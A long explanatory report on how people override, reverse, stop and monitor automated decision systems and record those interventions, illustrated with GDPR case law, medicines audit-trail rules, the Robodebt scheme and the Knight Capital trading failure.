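# Human intervention in automated decision systems: stop controls, overrides, reversal, anomaly detection and the audit trail

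## The four kinds of intervention and the records they leave

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision, or produces a score or recommendation used to make one. Banks use these systems to approve credit, employers to sort job applicants, and public agencies to assess benefit claims. Many use machine learning, but software that follows fixed rules written by a programmer also counts. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, uses an equally broad definition in its TechDispatch report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

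Regulators expect people to be able to step in when an automated decision system goes wrong, and they increasingly expect a record of each intervention. The rules use many names for these interventions, but most of the requirements cover four kinds: override, reversal, stop controls and anomaly detection. The four differ in when they happen and how much they change.

### One loan refusal

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the software company is the *provider* and the bank is the *deployer*. A provider develops a system or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that commissions a model for itself and runs it under its own name is both. The bank's system counts as a *high-risk AI system* because credit scoring is one of the categories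 to which the Act applies its full oversight and logging duties.

One Monday the bank's salary data feed fails, and the scoring system treats the missing salaries as zero. A woman with a steady job applies for a loan that morning. Her score falls below the cut-off, so the system rejects her application.

In an *override*, a person replaces or rejects a system's output in one case, before or as it takes effect. For example, a loan officer might notice a refusal before it goes out, check the applicant's payslips and grant the loan. Once the refusal has reached the applicant, it is too late for an override, but the bank can still carry out a *reversal*, which undoes a decision that has already taken effect and, where possible, its consequences. The bank might reopen her application on the original terms and correct any entry the refusal left on her credit file. These steps would not recover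 the flat she wanted to buy if she had already lost it.

Neither act helps the next applicant, whose salary the system also reads as zero. The bank needs a *stop control* for that, a means of halting all or part of a system and leaving it in a safe state. Suspending automated refusals and sending new applications to staff would probably leave it in a safe state, but cutting the power halfway through a batch would not, because some applicants would have been informed and others not.

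*Anomaly detection* uses checks to flag inputs, outputs or performance outside an expected range, so that a person can act. When the feed fails, a check on inputs would catch the run of zeros, and a check on outputs would catch a refusal rate that had doubled since Friday. The flag doesn't change any decision, but without it the officer sees the refusals one at a time, and each looks like a plausible decision about an applicant with no income.

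Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, described a real case in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026. A drug manufacturer used an AI tool to grade the seriousness of production faults, and its quality team approved every grade. Bhandari and the client later compared several months of grades by site and found that one site had never received a "high". The developers had trained the model on a sterile manufacturing plant, but this site did packaging. The model graded its faults lower because words such as "sterile" were missing. This is one consultant's account of one client, but the mechanism is general, because reviewers who see outputs one at a time cannot see a pattern across hundreds.

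A deployer also cannot count on the system to pass difficult cases to a person. The TechDispatch report points out that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed, unless its designers have built in an explicit way to defer or escalate. The report gives the example of a welfare system that detects a mismatch between income records and the income a claimant declared. Such a system should alert an operator and, where necessary, hand over the case.

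### Approving each decision, or supervising and stepping in

Engineers usually describe a person's role as being "in the loop" or "on the loop". But people apply "in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead ask whether the process would have produced a decision if the person had done nothing.

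A person's involvement is *constitutive*, and the person acts as a gate, if the process would not have run to its end without them. If the process would have run to its end anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed the result, the involvement is *corrective* and the person acts as a switch.

In the bank, one setting can determine which kind of intervention the officer makes. If no refusal goes out until an officer clicks "confirm", the officer's part is constitutive, even if the click is routine. If refusals go out at five o'clock unless an officer withdraws them, it is corrective. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between these two arrangements. A widely used scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, places them on neighbouring steps, with the veto window only slightly more automated than the approval.

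The setting also determines what evidence remains. A required confirmation leaves a record in every case, though the record may prove only that someone clicked. Under the five o'clock rule, an officer who read every file and rightly left them all alone leaves no record, and neither does an officer who was absent. As Baum and Laux stress, watching without intervening still has value, since the watcher would have stopped a defective output. To prove that the officer was watching, a bank must record it separately, for instance by logging which files the officer opened and for how long.

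Their taxonomy has three modes of corrective involvement. A *synchronous* supervisor can act on a decision before it takes effect, however long after the system's output that is. An officer who reviews the day's refusals overnight, before any letter is sent, still qualifies. An *asynchronous* supervisor reviews logs every day or week and adjusts how the system will treat later cases. *Anticipatory* control means setting limits in advance, such as the largest loan the system may grant or refuse alone, and revising them with experience. Reversal fits none of these modes because it changes a decision that has already taken effect. An applicant who has received a refusal needs that decision changed, and a weekly log review only helps later applicants.

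Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role. An overseer must be systematically prepared and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who approves every refusal without thinking is therefore in the loop but not overseeing, and a well-prepared supervisor may protect applicants better than a compulsory signature does. This argument is persuasive, but the case for restricting the term is less so. They propose the restriction to make language clearer, not as an interpretation of the AI Act, so a court could still treat a careful approver as an overseer. They also accept that one person often has to fill both roles, and recommend that someone independent then examine the aggregate pattern of decisions.

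Both roles depend on *meaningful human review*, which is review by a person with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The best-known threat to it is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. The TechDispatch report treats a process as equivalent in effect to an automated one if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation".

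People can also trust an algorithm too little. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment in which people forecast the success of songs. Participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, although the humans erred up to twice as often. A record that a reviewer overrode or accepted an output is therefore not enough to tell whether they judged well, and neither is the *override rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that people change, by itself. Reviewers can also be tested with a *seeded error*, a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether they notice it.

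### Logs, audit trails, documentation and explanations

Anyone who later checks whether the bank handled the refusal properly has to rely on records. People often use the names of four different kinds of record interchangeably.

A *log* is the system's automatic, time-stamped record of events, such as receiving an application, calculating a score or issuing a refusal. An *audit trail* is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct a decision, including who or what made it, when and on what basis. It would connect the log to the salary figure as the system read it, the model version, the officer's identity and the officer's reason for any change. *Technical documentation* covers the system's purpose, how the developers built and tested it, and its known limits, rather than any individual case. An *explanation* is an account of why the system produced an output, for a reviewer,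 an affected person or an auditor.

The failed salary feed shows how these differ. The log accurately records that the system received a zero and issued a refusal. The explanation, "income too low for the amount requested", correctly describes the calculation but is wrong about the applicant. The technical documentation may require missing salaries to go to a member of staff, but it cannot show whether that happened on Monday. To discover that the zero came from a broken feed, an investigator needs a trail that preserves the input together with its origin.

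### How medicines regulators defined the audit trail

The electronic audit trail took its legal form in the regulation of medicines. In March 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets the conditions under which the agency accepts electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper. A technician correcting a paper form can strike through the old figure and leave it legible, but typing over a database field destroys the old value unless the software keeps it.

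The central clause of eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails". Whenever an operator enters, changes or erases data in an electronic record, the system must record the action and its date and time independently of the operator. Changes must not obscure earlier entries. The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the records it concerns, and must let the FDA review and copy it. Other clauses limit access to authorised people and hold them accountable for actions taken under their electronic signatures. The section also requires a separate audit trail for changes to the system's documentation, so that an inspector can establish which version applied on a given day.

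The clause is incomplete for automated decisions because it covers what operators do to records but not what the software outputs, and because it does not require anyone to state the reason for a change.

The FDA also soon retreated from enforcing it. After manufacturers complained about cost and obstacles to new technology, the agency announced in *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) that it would read Part 11 narrowly and did not intend to enforce several requirements, including the audit trail, while it re-examined the rule. Firms must still obey the underlying record-keeping rules, including any that forbid changes which obscure previous entries. The agency advised them to decide on audit trails through a documented risk assessment, and said the trails were particularly appropriate where users create, modify or delete regulated records in normal operation. The audit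 trail clause was still in the regulations in June 2026.

The European counterpart is Annex 11 to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines. According to the trade journal PharmTech, it began as a 1991 document by international inspectors, which the EU adopted the following year. The current version, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), gives guidance on interpreting the GMP principles. It is less strict than Part 11 in that manufacturers need only consider, based on a risk assessment, whether to build in an audit trail of relevant changes and deletions. It goes further than Part 11 in saying that firms should document the reason for each change or deletion and review their audit trails regularly. Regular review matters because errors recorded in an unread trail will not be caught in time to correct them, though the trail may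 still help settle a dispute years later.

Annex 11 is now under revision, alongside a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* invited comments on both drafts between July and October 2025. The draft Annex 22 lets a manufacturer test a model less if an operator makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then write the operator's responsibility into the description of the system's intended use, monitor the operator's consistency as it would for any manual task, and keep records. Depending on the stakes, the operator may have to review every output. In Bhandari's experience, reported in Pharmaceutical Online, these requirements are harder to meet than the testing they partly replace, because most teams know far more about testing software than about showing that a person reviews consistently. The draft also suggests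 that models label low-confidence results "undecided", which would give reviewers a defined set of cases to look at.

The wording may still change. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) aim to send the Commission final texts of both annexes in the last quarter of 2026, according to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026). EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 for the publication of Annex 22. The largest open question is generative AI, which the draft bars from critical uses. EMA held a workshop on relaxing that restriction. The workshop questions, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), include how much human oversight a firm still needs once it has technical guardrails, and whether there are critical decisions for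 which no combination of oversight and guardrails is enough.

These medicines rules do not apply to banks, but a record of a loan refusal can easily include their main elements, which are a reliable time, an identifiable person, an earlier value that stays legible and a stated reason. These elements suggest the following minimum for the four interventions.

| Intervention | What it changes | Minimum record | Question an auditor can then answer |
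|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One output, before or as it takes effect | The system's output, the person's replacement, the person's identity, the time and the reason | Who departed from the system in this case, and on what grounds? |
| Reversal | One decision already in effect, and its consequences where possible | The original and new decisions, the person responsible, both times, the reason and the steps taken to repair the effects | How long did the first decision stand, and what did the bank put right? |
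| Stop control | All further decisions by the system, or by the part that stops | The person who gave the order, its scope and reason, the times of the order and of the actual halt, the handling of pending cases, and the restart | How many decisions went out between the order and the halt? |
| Anomaly detection | Nothing until a person responds | The check and its threshold, the value that crossed it, the time, the recipient of the alert and the response, including a choice to do nothing | Who knew of the problem, and how soon did they act? |

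## Human review and reversal of decisions about people, from 1978

Lawmakers limited what a computer could decide about a person long before regulators asked for stop controls or anomaly checks. The first limits concerned who made the decision. Rules about correcting a wrong decision came later and are still less complete.

### From the French law to Article 22

France passed its law on data processing, files and liberties in January 1978, after a public outcry over a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identity number. Article 2 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on automated processing that produced a profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision assessing someone's conduct. The word "sole" has caused problems ever since, because an organisation can try to avoid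 the rule by adding a person to the process.

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to every member state. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. A company that used the contract exception to turn someone down had to protect that person's interests, for instance by letting them put their point of view, but the directive did not mention human intervention.

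The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health.

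An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let a person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards. However, in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), found that the Dutch act implementing the GDPR lets public bodies automate decisions that do not involve profiling but leaves the safeguards to those bodies. The AP concluded that such decisions are lawful only if another statute supplies the safeguards, which the general act on administrative procedure can do in many cases. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D.

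"Human intervention" therefore has two roles under Article 22. If a loan officer properly reviews a refusal before the bank sends it, and can override it, the decision is not solely automated and the article does not apply. If the bank sends the refusal automatically under one of the exceptions, the applicant can ask for a person to look at it afterwards, and that person can reverse it.

### When a decision is "solely automated"

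Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A bank could not, for example, avoid it by paying someone to click "confirm". Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record in their data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage, but that record, like technical documentation, does not cover individual cases.

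The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that specialist staff had examined the cases. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic, because it had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first. An organisation that claims its reviewers made a real difference therefore needs evidence about the reviewers as well as a record that they took part.

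The rulings also help settle which effects are significant. According to the AP's summary, the court considered effects on how much work drivers received, and therefore on their income, as well as accusations that could cost them a taxi licence. The court also gave weight to the fact that some decisions recurred, each time further affecting earnings. The AP also infers from the rulings that a decision in someone's favour can fall under Article 22, because the test is whether that type of decision could significantly affect people.

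A harder problem arises when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. In 2014, under the law that implemented the 1995 directive, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a score was not itself an automated decision if a person at the lender still made the final one. The EU Court of Justice took a different view of the GDPR in December 2023, in case C-634/21. In that case, a lender had refused a woman a loan, and she had asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that the lenders made the decisions.

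The EU court held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The EU court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no special information, and the lender could not supply it because it did not know how the score worked. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

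The legal status of a score therefore depends on what its users do with it. The score may be only one input if our bank's officers regularly look beyond it and depart from it, but it counts as the decision if they follow it in nearly every case, even though an officer signs each letter. To know its own legal position, a credit agency would need to learn how often its customers depart from its scores, and few rules require them to tell it.

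The AP gives "decision" an equally broad meaning. Any choice a system makes can qualify if it has consequences for an individual, and the real limit is whether those consequences are legal or significant. The Dutch government had asked about software that picks out tax returns for manual checking. Selecting a return does not change anyone's tax, and the AP does not normally regard the extra trouble of a light, routine check as significant. But a higher chance of serious consequences can be significant, as can effects that last or recur. Automatically storing the selection, or sharing it for other uses, will quickly count as a significant effect.

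If a member of staff checks the selected returns, the AP expects them to know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision. The tax authority must be able to account for this, so that the taxpayer can challenge it in court. The final decision must also state that the authority used automated risk selection in preparing it.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new wording would instead state that such decisions are allowed only under the three exceptions, and the safeguards would remain. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

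The contract clause would probably have more practical effect than the new opening. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly, and our bank has loan officers who could assess every application, so it would struggle to show that it needs to automate refusals. The Commission's wording would remove that obstacle. More applicants would then depend on the right to have a person review their case after a refusal.

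Critics focused on the loss of the prohibition. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a ban with limited exceptions. EDPB and EDPS (2026), the board of European data protection authorities and the supervisor for EU institutions, asked for clarification to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound". According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the two bodies also wanted to retain the prohibition in principle. Both wordings permit the same three kinds of decision, but the older one is safer for individuals because the EU court's interpretation in the SCHUFA case applies to it.

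Member states largely sided with the critics. A June 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) restores the "right not to be subject" and removes the contract clarification from the article, but keeps it in recital 38. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding in the same way as articles. Under the same recital, an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

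Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets this move because he considers the clarification the most useful part of the Commission's rewrite. He also objects to the Council having the EDPB specify criteria for decisions under Article 22. That objection is weaker, because the GDPR already requires the board to issue guidelines on this subject.

The Council of the EU announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament has yet to settle its own. Its political groups were far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), and Rudl (2026) expects a position in February 2027 in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Negotiations between the institutions can start only once Parliament has a position, so the existing Article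 22 still applies.

### What makes an intervention meaningful

The case law shows organisations what kinds of human review are inadequate. In July 2025, after a public consultation, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published guidance in which it tried to describe adequate review. The accompanying press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), groups the relevant factors under people, technology and design, process, and governance.

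*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), begins with what a person can contribute that an algorithm cannot. A system might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would notice a misplaced comma. It might draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the address is protected. It might flag a warehouse employee for clocking in late when a reviewer would see that she had a dentist's appointment. In each case the reviewer needs information that the algorithm lacks or cannot interpret. The AP warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to decide which information matters.

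The draft therefore covers whether reviewers can disregard, complete or correct the data, as well as whether they can reject the output. In the bank example, an officer who can only change "refuse" to "grant" may correct one decision, but the false salary stays in the applicant's file and may lower her next score too.

More discretion for reviewers isn't always better, because they have biases of their own and contacting someone for more information can be a burden. People also find it hard to defend a judgement against a number. The AP imagines an interviewer who doubts a job applicant's leadership, then learns that an algorithm has scored it nine based on the cover letter. The interviewer may give way because experience is harder to put into words.

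On technology and design, the draft covers automation bias and its opposite, the interface, the amount and order of the data, and the effects of routine. Order matters because an officer who sees "refuse" before opening the file may read the file looking for reasons to agree. The AP describes a delivery company whose algorithm uses a customer's rating to select complaints for investigation. A reviewer separately considers whether the complaint is specific and serious, and the company decides only after both assessments.

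The process chapter deals with timing, workload, authority and support. An officer who has full authority to grant loans has little chance to use that authority with only two minutes per file. Governance covers how an organisation introduces the review, trains the reviewers, and tests and monitors the results. An organisation's interests can also undermine review. In one of the AP's examples, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often.

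The AP does not present the guidance as a checklist, and it leaves open whether an organisation should use an algorithm for the decision at all. It warns that focusing on the details of review can hide a larger problem with the decision itself. It is more optimistic about software that follows fixed rules, for which it thinks organisations can generally arrange meaningful intervention well. Robodebt, described below, followed a very simple rule, but review failed there.

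### How to reverse a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person contest a decision but does not set out how an organisation should correct it. Other parts of the GDPR cover some of the steps, for example by giving people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. The remaining steps depend on what the organisation must undo. In our example, the bank has discovered on Wednesday that its salary feed failed on Monday, and the woman with the steady job has complained.

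The bank should begin by finding everyone the fault affected, because most of them will not complain. It could search for applications with a salary of zero, but that would include people who really had no income. To exclude them, it needs the source of each figure, from the audit trail, and the times when the feed failed and recovered. If the same score sets credit card limits, the bank must also look beyond loan applications for existing customers whose limits may have been cut. If it keeps the search criteria and the resulting list, an auditor could repeat the search and see whom it missed.

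Next the bank corrects the outcomes. For many applicants it can insert the right salary and run the system again, using Monday's model version and lending criteria. If it uses Wednesday's criteria and they have become stricter, someone may lose a loan because of the bank's mistake. Where the correct salary is missing or disputed, an officer has to decide. Some refusals will stand, and the bank should record that it checked those as well.

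Correcting a decision may not undo its effects. The bank may also have to reopen an offer, refund a fee or restore a card limit. A public agency may have to repay money, lift a penalty or return a licence. The organisation should stop any continuing harm before the full review is complete. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who disputes the accuracy of their data can have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. Under Article 82, they can claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, which may help when the original position cannot be restored, as with the flat the applicant lost.

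The bank may also have passed the error on to others. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The bank can do this only if it logged who received which data. Telling a credit agency may not be enough, because other lenders may already have refused the applicant because of the bank's entry. Those lenders would have to reverse their own decisions, which Article 19 does not require.

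Finally, the bank adds the correction to its records without deleting the original refusal. This follows the principle in the FDA's audit trail rule that changes must not obscure earlier entries. Keeping both entries is consistent with the duty to keep personal data accurate, because the bank did refuse the loan on Monday and reverse the refusal on Thursday. The UK's data protection regulator gives the example of a misdiagnosis, which can stay in a patient's file as a record of what doctors believed at the time, provided the file makes the later finding clear. The bank should show the current decision first, so that nobody acts on the old one.

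### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a simple calculation to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, in a scheme known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023.

Welfare payments depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported as they went along. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the annual income that employers had declared to the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not resolve the difference, the department's system averaged the income by dividing the employer's total evenly across the fortnights of the employment period. It treated the result as what the person had earned in each fortnight.

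Suppose a casual worker is employed all year but has shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights, earning A$2,000 in each. In the other 13 she earns nothing and correctly claims a benefit. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She receives 13 full payments, A$6,500 in all, and owes nothing.

Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. At that income her benefit would fall by A$450, to A$50, so the system calculates that she should have received only A$650 over the 13 fortnights and raises a debt of A$5,850. The arithmetic is correct, but many different patterns of work can produce the same annual total, so the total can't show how much she earned in any one fortnight.

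Before Robodebt, departmental staff tended to get payslips from employers when the figures did not match. Robodebt shifted that work to recipients, who often had to find evidence of jobs they had left years before, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. If recipients did not reply, or could not prove their fortnightly earnings, the system used the average. An officer who reviewed the debt without new payslips had the same inadequate figure as the system.

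The method itself was also unlawful, so more careful review of each calculation could not have fixed the problem. According to the royal commission, government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind did not comply with social security law. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because an average did not prove that a debt existed. The department neither appealed against these decisions nor applied their reasoning to anyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily cite them.

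Each successful appeal thus reversed one debt while the system continued to produce others. Similarly, when a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department reduced it to zero and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. In November that year the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared her debt invalid. Days earlier, the government had stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

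In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million, to 373,000 people. The totals had grown by the time the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021. The court found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid what it had recovered, dropped the unpaid balance of about A$1 billion, and paid A$112 million in compensation. Two mothers told the royal commission that their sons took their own lives after the department pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

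The government could make the refunds because payment records showed how much each person had repaid. It was harder to separate debts based wholly or partly on averaged income from those based on payslips or bank statements, because this required a record of how staff or software had reached each figure. The government also had to find people who had since left the welfare system, and it asked them to update their bank details. It refunded averaged debts in full instead of working out what each person had really owed, which would have required fortnightly pay records that the scheme had not collected.

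## Stop controls and alerts in automated trading, from 2010

Robodebt ran for about four years before the government stopped it. A faulty trading system can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour. Financial regulators' rules are therefore more precise than data protection law about who must be able to stop a system, how quickly, and which limits must work automatically.

### The flash crash and the market access rule

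On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, investigated. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they concluded that one trader triggered the crash by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The trader used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As alarmed traders bought and sold faster, volume rose, so the algorithm also sold faster, finishing in 20 minutes.

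Stop controls operated at both the futures exchange and individual trading firms that afternoon. The exchange's automatic pause halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price began to recover. Some firms' systems also shut themselves down, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the staff considered whether the prices might be bad data, how close they were to their risk limits, and whether exchanges might later cancel trades. Shutting down was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it left fewer buyers in a falling market, which can make matters worse for everyone else.

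The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, that November. It had proposed the rule in January, before the crash, because some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity without checking those orders. The rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), covers firms with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that give customers access.

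These firms must apply limits before an order reaches the market. Their controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because the price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders. A broker must keep the financial limits under its direct and exclusive control so that customers cannot loosen them.

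The rule also requires a written description of the controls, a review of their effectiveness at least once a year, and an annual certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply. An investigator can use these documents to reconstruct which protections a firm thought it had on a given date, but the first case under the rule showed that the documents do not prove the protections worked.

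### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The details below come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent it to the market as smaller "child" orders. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders if anyone switched it on again.

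In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight began installing the code in stages on the router's eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

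At about 8.01 am on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to the router.

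Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account at the opening. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Staff had to spot problems themselves on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and ran late when volumes were high. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large positions were coming from.

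The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Removing a recent change is a common response to a software fault, but here it allowed incoming orders to activate the old code, Power Peg, on those servers too.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 of the stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought in the other 74. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Knight lost more than $460 million. It paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC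 (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that would have exposed the fault. It also had no procedure for halting the router when its output was abnormal, and no clear guidance on when technology staff should disconnect a system from the market. Staff therefore had to diagnose the problem, decide whether it justified a halt and work out how to carry one out while losses grew. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group.

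Knight's description of its controls had also omitted whole trading desks. Its chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and had not noticed that this differed from certifying that the controls themselves complied. In October 2011, a desk had mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

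The SEC could reconstruct the software changes back to 2003 and count the emails and trades, but its published order does not give the time of the attempted repair or of the first proposal to disconnect the router. An investigator would need those times to separate the delay in noticing the problem from the delay in deciding to stop.

### The EU rules on kill functionality, alerts and exceptions

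*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets out the EU's technical requirements for investment firms that use algorithms to trade. It has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept a version after leaving the EU.

A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any trading venue. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order, so that it can cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest. Compliance staff must have contact at all times with someone who can use the function.

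Cancelling orders does not stop an algorithm from sending new ones or remove the shares a firm has already bought. Firms therefore also need arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing the remaining positions without creating disorder in the market. They must test these arrangements every year. Knight's orders were executing so fast that cancelling the unexecuted ones would probably have achieved little unless staff also disconnected the router.

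An investigator can establish from the order records what a firm cancelled and when. RTS 6 does not specifically require the firm to record who used the kill functionality or why. The directive behind it requires firms to keep enough records for a supervisor to check compliance, but a firm has some freedom to decide what to record about an emergency.

RTS 6 also requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor a firm's algorithms in real time. The system must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and people must respond "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit. Firms that give clients direct electronic access to the market must record the alerts on those clients' orders, but RTS 6 has no equally explicit clause for alerts on a firm's own trading. An investigator can calculate when an alert was due, but may need the firm's internal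 logs and messages to find out who saw it and what they did.

Before an order goes out, automatic controls must check its price, value and volume, and limit the number of messages the firm sends. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system disables itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This protects the firm even if nobody is watching.

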